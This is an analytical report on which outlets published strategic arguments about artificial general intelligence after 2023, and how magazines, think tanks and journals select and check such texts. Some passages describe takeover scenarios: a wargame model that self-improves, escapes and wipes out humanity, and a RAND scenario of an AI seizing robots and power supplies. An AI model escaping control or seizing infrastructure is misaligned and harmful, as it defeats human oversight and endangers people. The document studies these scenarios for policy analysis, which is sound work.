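# Where strategic arguments about artificial general intelligence were published after 2023: policy magazines, think tanks and international relations journals

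## The argument that AGI is a security problem, and the four places it was published

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, unlike a program built for a single job such as translating text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build it. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing number of writers have argued that AGI is a national security problem. In their view, the first state to build it could gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage over its rivals, and the race to build it could cause a war or a disaster before anyone wins.

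Arguments about power and war between states normally belong to international relations (IR), an academic field that publishes much of its work in refereed journals. The best-known versions of the argument that AGI is a security problem appeared instead in *Foreign Affairs* and similar magazines, in reports from RAND and other think tanks, and in long documents that authors put online themselves. The outlet determines who checks a text, how quickly it comes out and who reads it, so these outlets may have shaped the argument as well as its audience.

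### What the terms mean

Authors define AGI differently, and their definitions affect what they can claim about strategy. TIME's 2025 magazine article *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* defines AGI as a system that can do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. Business Today's news explainer *'AI is like fake news'* sets a lower bar, defining AGI as AI equivalent to a human. It places AGI between "narrow" AI, which does single tasks, and superintelligence. It classifies today's systems as narrow, but that label is a poor fit for chatbots that write code, translate and draft letters in one conversation.

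Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal defines it more strictly, as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. Segal directs the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Many leaders of the main AI companies believe in scaling laws, the idea that performance improves at a predictable rate as developers increase model size, data and computing power. If those laws hold, Segal writes, superintelligence could come within three to five years, but other researchers are more sceptical.

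Human-level AI could lead to superhuman AI by automating AI research. A company with a system as good as a human software engineer could run a million copies of it to design a better system, which would then design an even better one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge described such a process in a 1993 essay and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years.

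An author who means human-level AGI still has to explain why a rival who builds it a year later would be at a lasting disadvantage. If the author means superintelligence, the disadvantage is easier to explain, but the forecast needs much more defending. Some texts switch from one meaning to the other partway through.

### How AGI could shift power between states

The security argument starts from the fact that developers can copy software cheaply. A state with one AGI system would therefore soon have a great many, each finishing in minutes work that takes a person hours or weeks. The state could use them for surveillance, weapons research and hacking. TIME reported that officials expected AGI to speed up all of these, and that the first country to have it might find a way to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal.

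Many IR scholars accept the nuclear revolution thesis, that nobody can safely conquer a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, whatever the balance of other forces. If that still holds in a world with AGI, the country that comes second loses income and influence but keeps its independence. If AGI could reliably find and disable the other side's missiles and submarines, the country that comes second might lose its independence too.

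The leader also has to stay ahead. Segal describes how that could happen if companies can use advanced models to develop better ones. The gap between leaders and followers would widen, and middle powers such as Japan, India and the Gulf states would never catch up. By his figures, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips as of May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. The middle powers hope that spreading AI through an economy will matter as much as inventing it. If they are right, there is much less to gain from racing to be first.

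Fear of the rival drives the race even when neither side is sure what AGI would do. TIME's article describes a session of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise in Paris for 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. No team spent anything on safety research. In the game's version of 2027, one team released a model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and wiped out humanity. The exercise is weak evidence about the future, because its designers believe that powerful AI is near and probably dangerous and wrote that belief into the rules. But it does illustrate how teams can each act sensibly, given their suspicions, and together produce the worst available outcome.

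Segal warns that private firms could also seize power if they reached superintelligence, using cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons. He points out that firms now fund AI research as governments once funded research in nuclear physics and space. Firms invested over $109 billion in AI in the United States in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Other writers fear that the system would escape human control and nobody would win.

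### AGI and military AI

Scholars and lawyers were writing about AI in war well before ChatGPT. They covered autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, and software that proposes targets, sorts intelligence or suggests courses of action to commanders. They asked about particular uses, such as whether a commander can be held responsible for a strike that a machine chose, or whether fast machines leave too little time to stop a crisis. None of this requires AGI, since a drone can pick its own target with limited software. AGI could also shift power without being used in weapons, by speeding up one country's science and economy.

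Arguments about AGI are easily confused with arguments about military AI. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal writes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk even as the company's model Claude was supporting American operations in Iran. Anthropic is trying to build something like AGI, but the dispute was about military AI, because it concerned what armed forces may do with a model they already have. Segal draws from it the broader question of whether firms or the state should govern AI, which belongs with the arguments about AGI.

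Official statements have since made the confusion worse by using a term from the AGI debate for the older subject of human control of weapons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "SI [super intelligence] should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

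Anyone searching for writing on AGI therefore needs to read more than the titles. A search for "AI" in IR journals returns articles about drones and targeting. In American government documents from late September 2026 onwards, a search for "super intelligence" returns almost anything about machine learning.

### Four kinds of publication

Writers on AGI and strategy have had four main outlets, which differ most in who can stop a text from appearing. At a refereed journal such as *International Security*, the editors reject some manuscripts outright (a desk rejection) and send others to outside specialists, usually anonymous, before they decide. At a policy magazine such as *Foreign Affairs*, which runs short essays for officials and general readers, the editors choose and revise the texts themselves. At a think tank, an institute that produces policy research and advice, managers choose the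 reviewers and decide which projects go ahead, often with a client or donor in mind. Authors can also self-publish, which requires nobody's permission.

| Kind of publication | Who selects | Who checks | Who pays | Who reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed IR journal | Academic editors | Outside specialists, usually anonymous and unpaid | Mostly university libraries, through subscriptions; universities pay the authors' salaries | Scholars and students |
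| Policy magazine | Staff editors, who also invite authors | The same editors | Subscribers, advertisers, sometimes a parent institution | Officials, journalists, business people, general readers |
| Think-tank report | Research managers, sometimes with a client | Colleagues and reviewers of the institute's choosing | Governments, foundations, companies, private donors | Officials, legislative staff, other analysts |
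| Self-published document | The author | Friends and colleagues, if the author asks them | The author, an employer or a donor | Anyone who comes across it, at first often people in the AI industry |

The boundaries between policy magazines, think tanks and journals are loose. CFR is a think tank that also publishes *Foreign Affairs*. A scholar may post a working paper, which is a research paper made public before or without refereeing, and publish a revised version in a journal two years later. Until then, readers can't assume that referees have checked the paper, even if it looks academic.

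Articles also quote material from other outlets. Segal's article appeared on the website of CFR, where he holds a chair named after a donor. To support his case, he quotes researchers at OpenAI and an essay by the political analyst Ian Bremmer in *Foreign Affairs*. TIME's article quotes essays by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who both have an interest in readers believing that AGI is close. Two articles prove little about a whole literature, but in both, claims from companies and magazines reach a policy audience without first appearing in a refereed article.

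### Why scholars publish in IR journals

Scholars use journals to try to work out which explanations of war, deterrence and alliances are sound. An author has to state how an argument differs from earlier work and what evidence supports it, and specialists who may dislike the argument look for flaws in it. After publication, other scholars extend or criticize the article, sometimes for decades. This scrutiny would be useful for a claim such as "the first state with AGI will dominate the others", because international relations scholars have spent 80 years arguing about a similar claim for nuclear weapons. But a manuscript can easily take a year or more to get from submission to print.

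Publication in these journals is also how many academics get and keep their jobs. A new professor at an American university usually has around six years before colleagues decide on tenure, a permanent post. At research universities, they give most weight to articles in leading refereed journals and books from university presses. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* may reach a minister, but a hiring or tenure committee will usually treat it as a welcome extra. A young scholar who spends two years on an article about AGI therefore runs the risk that referees won't take the subject seriously, which a RAND analyst doesn't face because writing reports is the job.

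### Official use of "superintelligence" in 2026

Governments had taken up AGI before most IR scholars wrote about it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, later told TIME that in 2022 he began planning across government departments for AGI's possible arrival. Officials from Defense, State, Energy, Commerce and other bodies met in the White House Situation Room and played out how a race with China might go. The details are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much published arguments influenced those meetings.

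Senior officials' interest in AGI was uneven after that. The AI Action Plan that Trump released in July 2025 did not mention AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, told TIME that most people in the administration thought the idea of a runaway "intelligence explosion" was overblown. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) still used the ordinary term "Artificial Intelligence (AI)".

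On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Late on the 25th, after a state visit by Xi, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two governments would discuss the technology's dangers and advantages. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the text. The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) confirmed the announcement in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* and noted that it was unclear which incidents would count.

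The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but only the American text includes it. The Chinese list of results, in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The executives committed their companies to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The new term "super intelligence" appears only in the accord's title, according to The Free Press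 Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*; the body refers to "technology" that each company must develop safely.

The same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The Hindustan Times printed the full order in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Under section 3, the new term covers "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in existing law, which means machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That includes programs that recommend films. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress.

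So the word is poor evidence that Washington had accepted the strategic case about AGI. Officials' actions and statements around it are better evidence. At the signing Trump said that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. This is the AGI race argument in its simplest form. In November Bessent said that the dialogue should let the two countries exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Arms-control specialists would recognise this as an attempt by rivals to manage a shared danger.

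Within four years of ChatGPT's release, claims about who would win an AI race, and about the dangers of running one, had reached summit meetings between the two strongest states. International relations scholars study such meetings, yet the texts that set out those claims at length came mainly from magazines, think tanks and authors working alone. Journals may have been late to the subject because they publish slowly, because referees doubted it, or because scholars did not submit manuscripts. They may also have been less late than critics suppose.

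Any claim that these other outlets were "first" applies only to international relations and the years after ChatGPT's release. Interdisciplinary journals such as *AI & Society* and *Global Policy* had published strategic arguments about advanced AI years earlier.

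## How Foreign Affairs and similar magazines choose and edit essays on AGI

The Council on Foreign Relations has published *Foreign Affairs* since 1922, and its board appoints the editor. Daniel Kurtz-Phelan is the seventh, according to the Council's announcement, *CFR Board Appoints New Leadership at Foreign Affairs*. He worked at the magazine early in his career, left for the State Department and later returned. The announcement lists George Kennan's 1947 essay "The Sources of Soviet Conduct", which gave American officials a rationale for containing the Soviet Union, among the magazine's most influential articles. Authors who write there about AGI also hope to reach officials, and they have to satisfy an editor who has worked in government.

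### From pitch to publication

Either the author or the editors can propose an essay. *Foreign Affairs* accepts pitches (short proposals) and finished manuscripts year-round, and asks authors to include a note on their positions, recent publications and experience. Some authors can also contact an editor directly. The Miller Center, a research institute at the University of Virginia, gives scholars a list of opinion editors to approach. *Op-Ed contacts* (2026) names Kurtz-Phelan himself as the contact for *Foreign Affairs*. The list may be out of date, since the address it gives for another magazine, *War on the Rocks*, no longer accepts pitches.

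Editors also plan exchanges. Kurtz-Phelan said in *Publishing in a Polarized World*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview recorded before the 2024 American election, that the next issue would carry several responses to an essay on China by two Republicans, Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher. Some of the responses would be by people who had served under Presidents Biden and Obama.

He also said that when the editors judge an idea, they ask whether the author has credibility on the subject, which can come from a serious job in government, from reporting or from a doctoral thesis. His example was a young researcher who knows more than anyone else about migrant caravans from Guatemala. The editors also want the author to argue in good faith and the essay to move a debate forward instead of repeating a consensus.

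Above all, Kurtz-Phelan wants authors to propose something. Anyone can list decades of failure to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, he said, but it is much harder to say what else a government should do, and his editors press authors for that. If a scholar offers a new framework, the editors ask what an official should do with it. When the subject is AGI, a careful scholar might conclude that nobody yet knows whether it would change the military balance, and stop there. A magazine author has to go on to advise a government, and the advice can make the forecast behind it look firmer than it is.

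Kurtz-Phelan compared editing to interviewing. He talks to authors by phone and asks questions until he has the elements of the essay. He wants a 19-year-old student to be able to follow the result. He mentioned online pieces of 3,000 or 4,000 words and a complicated argument of 5,000. The journal *International Security* asks for 8,000 to 15,000 words, including footnotes, and hides authors' names from outside reviewers, according to the Belfer Center's *Submission Guidelines*.

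*Foreign Affairs* has no fact-checkers and relies on authors to make sure that what they write is true. It tries to avoid footnotes but expects authors to be able to supply a citation for any fact or quotation. Its submission guidance does not mention outside reviewers. Authors must also affirm that no AI tool generated any of their text. *Manuscript Submissions*, the version of the guidance online in April 2024, did not include this condition.

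Two early essays on AI show what this process lets through. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison reported that "some experts" thought machines would probably begin to set their own objectives within five years. They named none of these experts, so readers can't judge whether the experts' worry was justified. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then headed Inflection AI, wrote in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) that the computing power used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years. They restated this as a five-billion-fold increase, but ten years of tenfold growth is a ten-billion-fold increase. The error doesn't affect their argument, though a fact-checker would probably have asked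 about it.

These looser checks let authors publish quickly. Bremmer and Suleyman's essay went online on 16 August 2023, ahead of the September/October print issue. Kissinger and Allison's appeared on 13 October and urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI around a summit in San Francisco that November, advice that would have been useless a few weeks later. Even print essays can cover recent news. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), in the November/December issue, discusses a fee for skilled-worker visas that the Trump administration had announced in September.

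*Foreign Affairs* does not let authors publish the same piece elsewhere at the same time without its knowledge, and it puts most of its articles behind a paywall. New essays may be free for the first few days. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell told readers to click soon on the 2025 cover article he wrote with Abraham Newman, because it would probably go back behind the paywall.

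Neither the guidance nor the interview with Kurtz-Phelan gives an acceptance rate or the usual time from pitch to publication. Kurtz-Phelan also did not say what share of essays the editors commission, or whether they ever show drafts on technical subjects to a specialist. An editor may well have sent an AGI essay to a computer scientist, but readers cannot tell whether this happened.

### War on the Rocks and Foreign Policy

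*War on the Rocks*, an online magazine about defence, is more open about its process than *Foreign Affairs*. According to its *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*, the editors reject about 95 per cent of pitches and submissions, and take from one day to over a week to review and edit a draft they have requested. They want 800 to 2,500 words, with hyperlinks for factual statements to make checking easier, and they often send drafts to experts on the subject. A short online article about AGI may therefore get more outside scrutiny than a long essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

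The editors of *War on the Rocks* are also stricter about who may write. They look for military service, a career in government or refereed publications, and they no longer take pitches from doctoral students without other relevant experience.

*Foreign Policy* asks authors to cite their sources, consider counterarguments and declare any affiliation that could look like a conflict of interest. It prefers drafts under 1,800 words. An author writing about AGI at that length has to explain what it is, why it might come soon, how it would shift power and what a government should do, and at least one of those points will probably get only a sentence or two.

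### Which essays are about AGI

Most of the prominent *Foreign Affairs* essays on AI and power make arguments that would hold even if AGI never arrived. In *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman define AGI as the point where AI exceeds human performance at any given task. They call the danger that it could improve and copy itself beyond human control "admittedly speculative", and they place it furthest away in a list that starts with online misinformation. Their main claim is that AI companies should attend international summits and sign the agreements, because a few firms control the technology and governments move too slowly. They call this approach "technoprudentialism", after the bodies that watch for risks to the world's financial system. The essay discloses that Suleyman ran one of the companies that would take part.

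Kissinger and Allison never use the term AGI in *The Path to AI Arms Control*. They argue that the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, have little time to agree on limits, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. They reject a pause in AI development, arguing that no great power has ever given up a technology that a rival might use against it. They also say AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies build it, inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles, and it advances too fast for long negotiations. They base their alarm on two years of conversations with technology leaders, so much of their evidence came from people in the industry.

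Ben Buchanan, who was President Biden's special adviser on AI, and his former White House colleague Tantum Collins wrote that American AI companies need the government's help to get electricity, recruit foreign scientists and guard against spies. In return, the companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. The *Foreign Affairs* note for a podcast with Buchanan describes this bargain as necessary to advance American AI. The essay relies on Anthropic's estimate that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, and it discloses that Buchanan advises Anthropic. The proposal doesn't depend on AGI, since the companies' demand for power comes from products they already sell.

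In July 2025, Foreign Affairs published *The Real AI Race* by Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor and former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND. The essay opens with American officials' talk of winning a race with China. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, their summary of the essay, defines AGI as a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. Kahl and Mitre count the race to build it as one of five. The others are to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, spread it through the economy, supply the rest of the world with chips and data centres, and avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety.

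Kahl and Mitre's argument depends on how long a lead in AGI would last. They estimate that the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and they expect frontier models to become easier to obtain. If so, being first may matter little, and the country that makes better use of the technology wins. They point out that China is already strong at this, for example in its lead in installing industrial robots. They recommend tax credits for AI in manufacturing, retraining for workers and cheaper infrastructure for poorer countries. But if recursive self-improvement works, a lead of a few months might be decisive, and the other four races they describe would matter much less. They don't rule this out, which may be why they also want strict controls on chip exports.

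Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2025), subtitled "Neither America Nor China Can Achieve True Tech Dominance", goes further in the same direction. It begins with the Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 and objects to treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. Early in 2026, Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, warned in *The AI Divide* that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind.

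By 2026, some writers had stopped choosing between forecasts. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes confident policy arguments for resting on hidden assumptions about how AI will develop. People who put frontier research first assume that breakthroughs will build on one another and be hard to copy, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. The essay treats AGI as one uncertain future among several, which is easier to defend than a predicted date. It presents eight possible "worlds" and recommends choices that would protect the American lead in several of them.

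| Essay | Published | Main claim | Does it depend on AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bremmer and Suleyman | August 2023 | Companies must help to govern AI, because states can't do it alone | No; AGI is a distant and speculative risk |
| Kissinger and Allison | October 2023 | The United States and China should negotiate limits on AI now | No, though it expects machines that set their own goals |
| Kahl and Mitre | July 2025 | Using AI well matters as much as building it first | No; AGI is one race of five |
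| Chorev and Predd | July 2025 | Washington should plan now for AI crises | Partly; AGI is one possibility to plan for |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | 2025 | Nuclear deterrence will probably limit what an AI leader can do | Partly; a very fast advance is the main exception |
| Buchanan and Collins | November/December 2025 | AI companies and the government need each other | No |
| Winter-Levy and Leicht | February 2026 | The race could leave most countries behind | No |

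Some authors may have had little reason to argue that AGI was coming because their readers already believed it. Farrell describes four beliefs that officials in Washington and people in Silicon Valley shared in early 2025: competition with China outweighs everything else, AGI is very close, whoever builds it first will probably win, and control over advanced chips is America's great advantage. Farrell himself doubted that AGI was very close. By his account, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt helped spread this outlook but within months argued in the *New York Times* that America should stop fixating on AGI.

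### Chorev and Predd: planning for the worst

Matan Chorev and Joel Predd (2025), both of RAND, begin *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* with the claim that national security leaders rarely choose their own agenda. The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab uprisings drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ruined Joe Biden's hope for stable relations with Moscow. In their view, policymakers could see many of the trends behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst of what might follow.

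They then put AI in the same class and expect it, and possibly AGI, to cause even greater disruption. As evidence, they cite the priority that Washington and Beijing give to AI, the companies racing to build AGI, and daily news of breakthroughs, job losses and fears of an engineered pandemic.

They then concede that nobody can know how AI will develop, but conclude that leaders, whether optimistic or pessimistic about the technology, need to be ready for events that could come this decade or even during the current presidential term. They want Washington to prepare for difficult trade-offs and find practical steps it can take now to reduce risks and strengthen American competitiveness. They predict that some ideas that look unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight.

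This reasoning doesn't require AGI to be likely. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and planning costs less than a war. The argument suits magazine editors who want practical advice on an uncertain subject, because officials can follow a recommendation to plan whether or not the forecast comes true.

But the three historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because all of them are crises that happened. A fair comparison would include crises that governments prepared for but that never arrived. The examples also don't show that planning would have helped, since leaders can ignore a plan. The evidence about AI mostly shows that governments, companies and journalists expect great change. They may be right, but they read the same forecasts and talk to the same companies, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

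The argument also doesn't establish how much planning is enough. Paying a few staff to run exercises would be worthwhile even if the chance of AGI this decade were one in a hundred. Nationalizing the AI companies would be justified only if AGI were much more likely. Chorev and Predd deliberately avoid giving a probability, so their case is strong for cheap preparations and gets weaker as the preparations become more expensive.

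### Winter-Levy and Lalwani: would AI end nuclear deterrence?

In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined the fear that AGI could disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. They later explained their reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that runs a podcast.

They start from the nuclear revolution thesis and apply it to coercion as well as conquest. By their figures, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington can't compel Moscow to give up anything it regards as vital, because Moscow can threaten to escalate. Between nuclear powers, the side that cares more and will run greater risks has the advantage, even if it has fewer weapons and less money.

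This protection depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. AI would therefore let one state dominate another only if it destroyed that ability. Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three ways this might happen. An attacker could find and destroy every enemy weapon at once, disable the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that survived a first strike.

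To test the idea of destroying every weapon, they start with submarines, which are the hardest to find. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely works in seawater, and modern vessels are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could help a navy combine faint signals from sonar, instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could carry more sensors.

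Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. Covering even part of the ocean would take a huge number of drones, most of which have little endurance, and some sensors would have to sit in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine underwater to confuse the search. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could not win a meaningful victory. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

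Missiles on trucks pose a similar problem, because crews can move them often and hide them under nets, in tunnels or beneath bridges. Lalwani also asks whether a president who heard that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it without question. If he had any doubt, he would have to weigh the loss of American cities against the system's report, which he could not test in advance.

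Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that while deterrence holds, a lead in AI brings large economic and military advantages but not domination. Lalwani accepts that a "fast takeoff", a sudden and very rapid improvement in AI, could change this, because the rival would have no time for countermeasures. Winter-Levy also leaves room for inventions nobody can yet foresee. There is a precedent for a temporary gap in deterrence. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic.

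People who believe in superintelligence will object, fairly, that the two exceptions cover exactly the case they are worried about. The detailed arguments about sonar and drones apply best to AI that improves the methods navies already use. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible again. Still, because of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's work, anyone who claims that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence now has to explain how it would find every submarine and how the attacker could be sure that it had.

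### Who writes the essays

The seven essays in the table have 13 authors, one of whom, Winter-Levy, wrote two. Eight of the 13 had worked for the American government: Kissinger, Allison, Kahl, Mitre, Chorev, Lalwani, Buchanan and Collins. At the time of writing, six authors had posts at think tanks, three taught at universities and two ran companies. The other two were Kissinger, who was 100, and Collins, whom the magazine identified only by his former White House job. All three university teachers had served in government.

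Five of the eight former officials had worked for Biden. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has since written for the magazine too, about technology competition with China. Mitre had worked at the Pentagon during Trump's first term, and Kurtz-Phelan said in 2024 that several very senior officials from that administration had written for the magazine. Timing may explain why so many of the 13 came from Biden's team. His staff left office in January 2025, as interest in AGI was growing, and had time to write and a record to defend.

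The numbers are small and cover well-known essays, not a sample of everything the magazine has published on AI. They do show that readers met the subject mainly through people who had held government posts or worked at think tanks, and hardly at all through scholars who had worked only at universities. The editors may prefer former officials, or former officials may send in more and better proposals. Only the magazine's file of rejected pitches could show which explanation is right.

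## How think tanks start, check and publish reports on AGI

Think tank managers can set up a team for a subject and keep it going for years, whether or not anyone outside has asked for its reports. RAND, an American non-profit research organization that has worked for the armed forces since the 1940s, set up such a team for AGI in December 2023. Magazine editors, by contrast, choose from essays that authors propose or ask a known author for one.

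### Who starts the work at RAND, and who pays

RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative later became a Center. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd gave it one question to answer, which was how the American government should respond to the possible emergence of AGI. They concede that nobody is sure when AGI might come or what it would do. But they accept AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as "a technically credible possibility", because assuming otherwise would leave the United States without ideas if AGI arrived. They also promise plenty of disagreement inside the project, but that disagreement starts from this assumption, so a researcher who rejects it would have little to do there.

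No client commissioned RAND's work on the geopolitics of AGI, according to the project's web page, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. RAND funds the work with income from its operations and philanthropic gifts. It names no donors on that page but links to a separate list of funders.

One objection to donor funding is that people who pay for research on AGI and national security probably already believe that AGI is near, dangerous or both. Some may also own shares in AI companies. These donors can influence what officials hear without changing any findings. If they pay for twenty researchers to study AGI and nobody pays for twenty to study the limits of current software, officials will hear a great deal about AGI.

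In *Research Integrity*, RAND promises to train staff, screen projects for conflicts of interest, require disclosure, and publish its findings and funding sources. It also states that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. These rules protect a study's conclusions. Screening could also stop a project that a donor wanted for selfish reasons, but it can't get a study done if nobody funds it.

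Some RAND researchers have questioned the focus on winning a race to AGI. Mitre argued with Kahl in *Foreign Affairs* that building AGI first was only one of five contests, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise Washington to avoid disaster on the way to AGI instead of trying to win. These conclusions are evidence against the suspicion that RAND writes what AI companies want to hear. They are weaker evidence against the suspicion that donors influence its choice of subject, since a donor worried about AGI would welcome both.

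### Reviewed, but not refereed

RAND reviews its reports under its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), the fourth revision of standards that date from 1997. The six headings are engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. Staff apply the standards when a project starts, during it and when they review the finished product. Under rigor, recommendations must follow logically from the findings. Under transparency, a team must report its sources of support, assumptions, data, methods and limitations as fully as it can. The standards mention reviewers but don't require them to come from outside RAND.

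In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues thank two peer reviewers, Dwight Phillips and Shaun Ee, for greatly improving the report. The report does not give the reviewers' employers, so readers can't tell from it whether either worked outside the think tank.

The report was therefore reviewed, but not in the way a journal would review it. RAND pays the authors, runs the review and publishes the result, whereas a journal's editor does not employ the author. Naming the reviewers has an advantage, since their reputations could suffer if they miss something obvious, but an anonymous referee may find it easier to write that the whole project was a mistake.

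Other institutes have looser checks. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a workshop on futures that included AGI and published the results as *AI National Security Scenarios*. The organizers invited participants to comment on a draft and warned that the final text did not necessarily reflect everyone's views. Participants can correct mistakes about what somebody said at the workshop, but they are badly placed to notice that the organizers should have invited different people.

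### Research Reports and Expert Insights

RAND publishes its AGI work mainly in two series. Its Research Reports describe a method as well as a conclusion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a set of "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants in each exercise face a scenario that is both an urgent crisis for the United States and a sign of where AI is heading, and someone playing the national security adviser leads them through what it means. RAND has run hundreds of such simulations. In another Research Report, RAND described a scenario in which an AI takes control of robots, drones, and water and power supplies. These games show how people who accept an invitation to play behave under the organizers' rules, but a critic can at least ask what the rules were and who played.

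RAND's Expert Insights series "presents perspectives on timely policy issues", according to the page for *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026). An Expert Insights paper can consist entirely of argument. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026), for example, applies the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between two kinds of reason to American AI strategy. Some reasons hold for anyone, such as the reason to reduce suffering because it is bad, while others come from a particular role or relationship. A reviewer can test the logic of such a paper but has no data or interviews to check. RAND also used the series to publish the essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a joint volume with Perry World House, an institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

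RAND's best-known text on AGI, in which Mitre and Predd set out five national security problems, is also an Expert Insights paper. Its authority comes from their experience and from how well it sorts the concerns, since they ran no experiment or survey.

### The five problems

Mitre and Predd published the paper in February 2025. A month later, Mitre presented its argument to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. He gave no date or probability for this. He called AGI "plausible" and its consequences so profound that officials should plan for it, and he introduced each of the five problems with "might" or "could".

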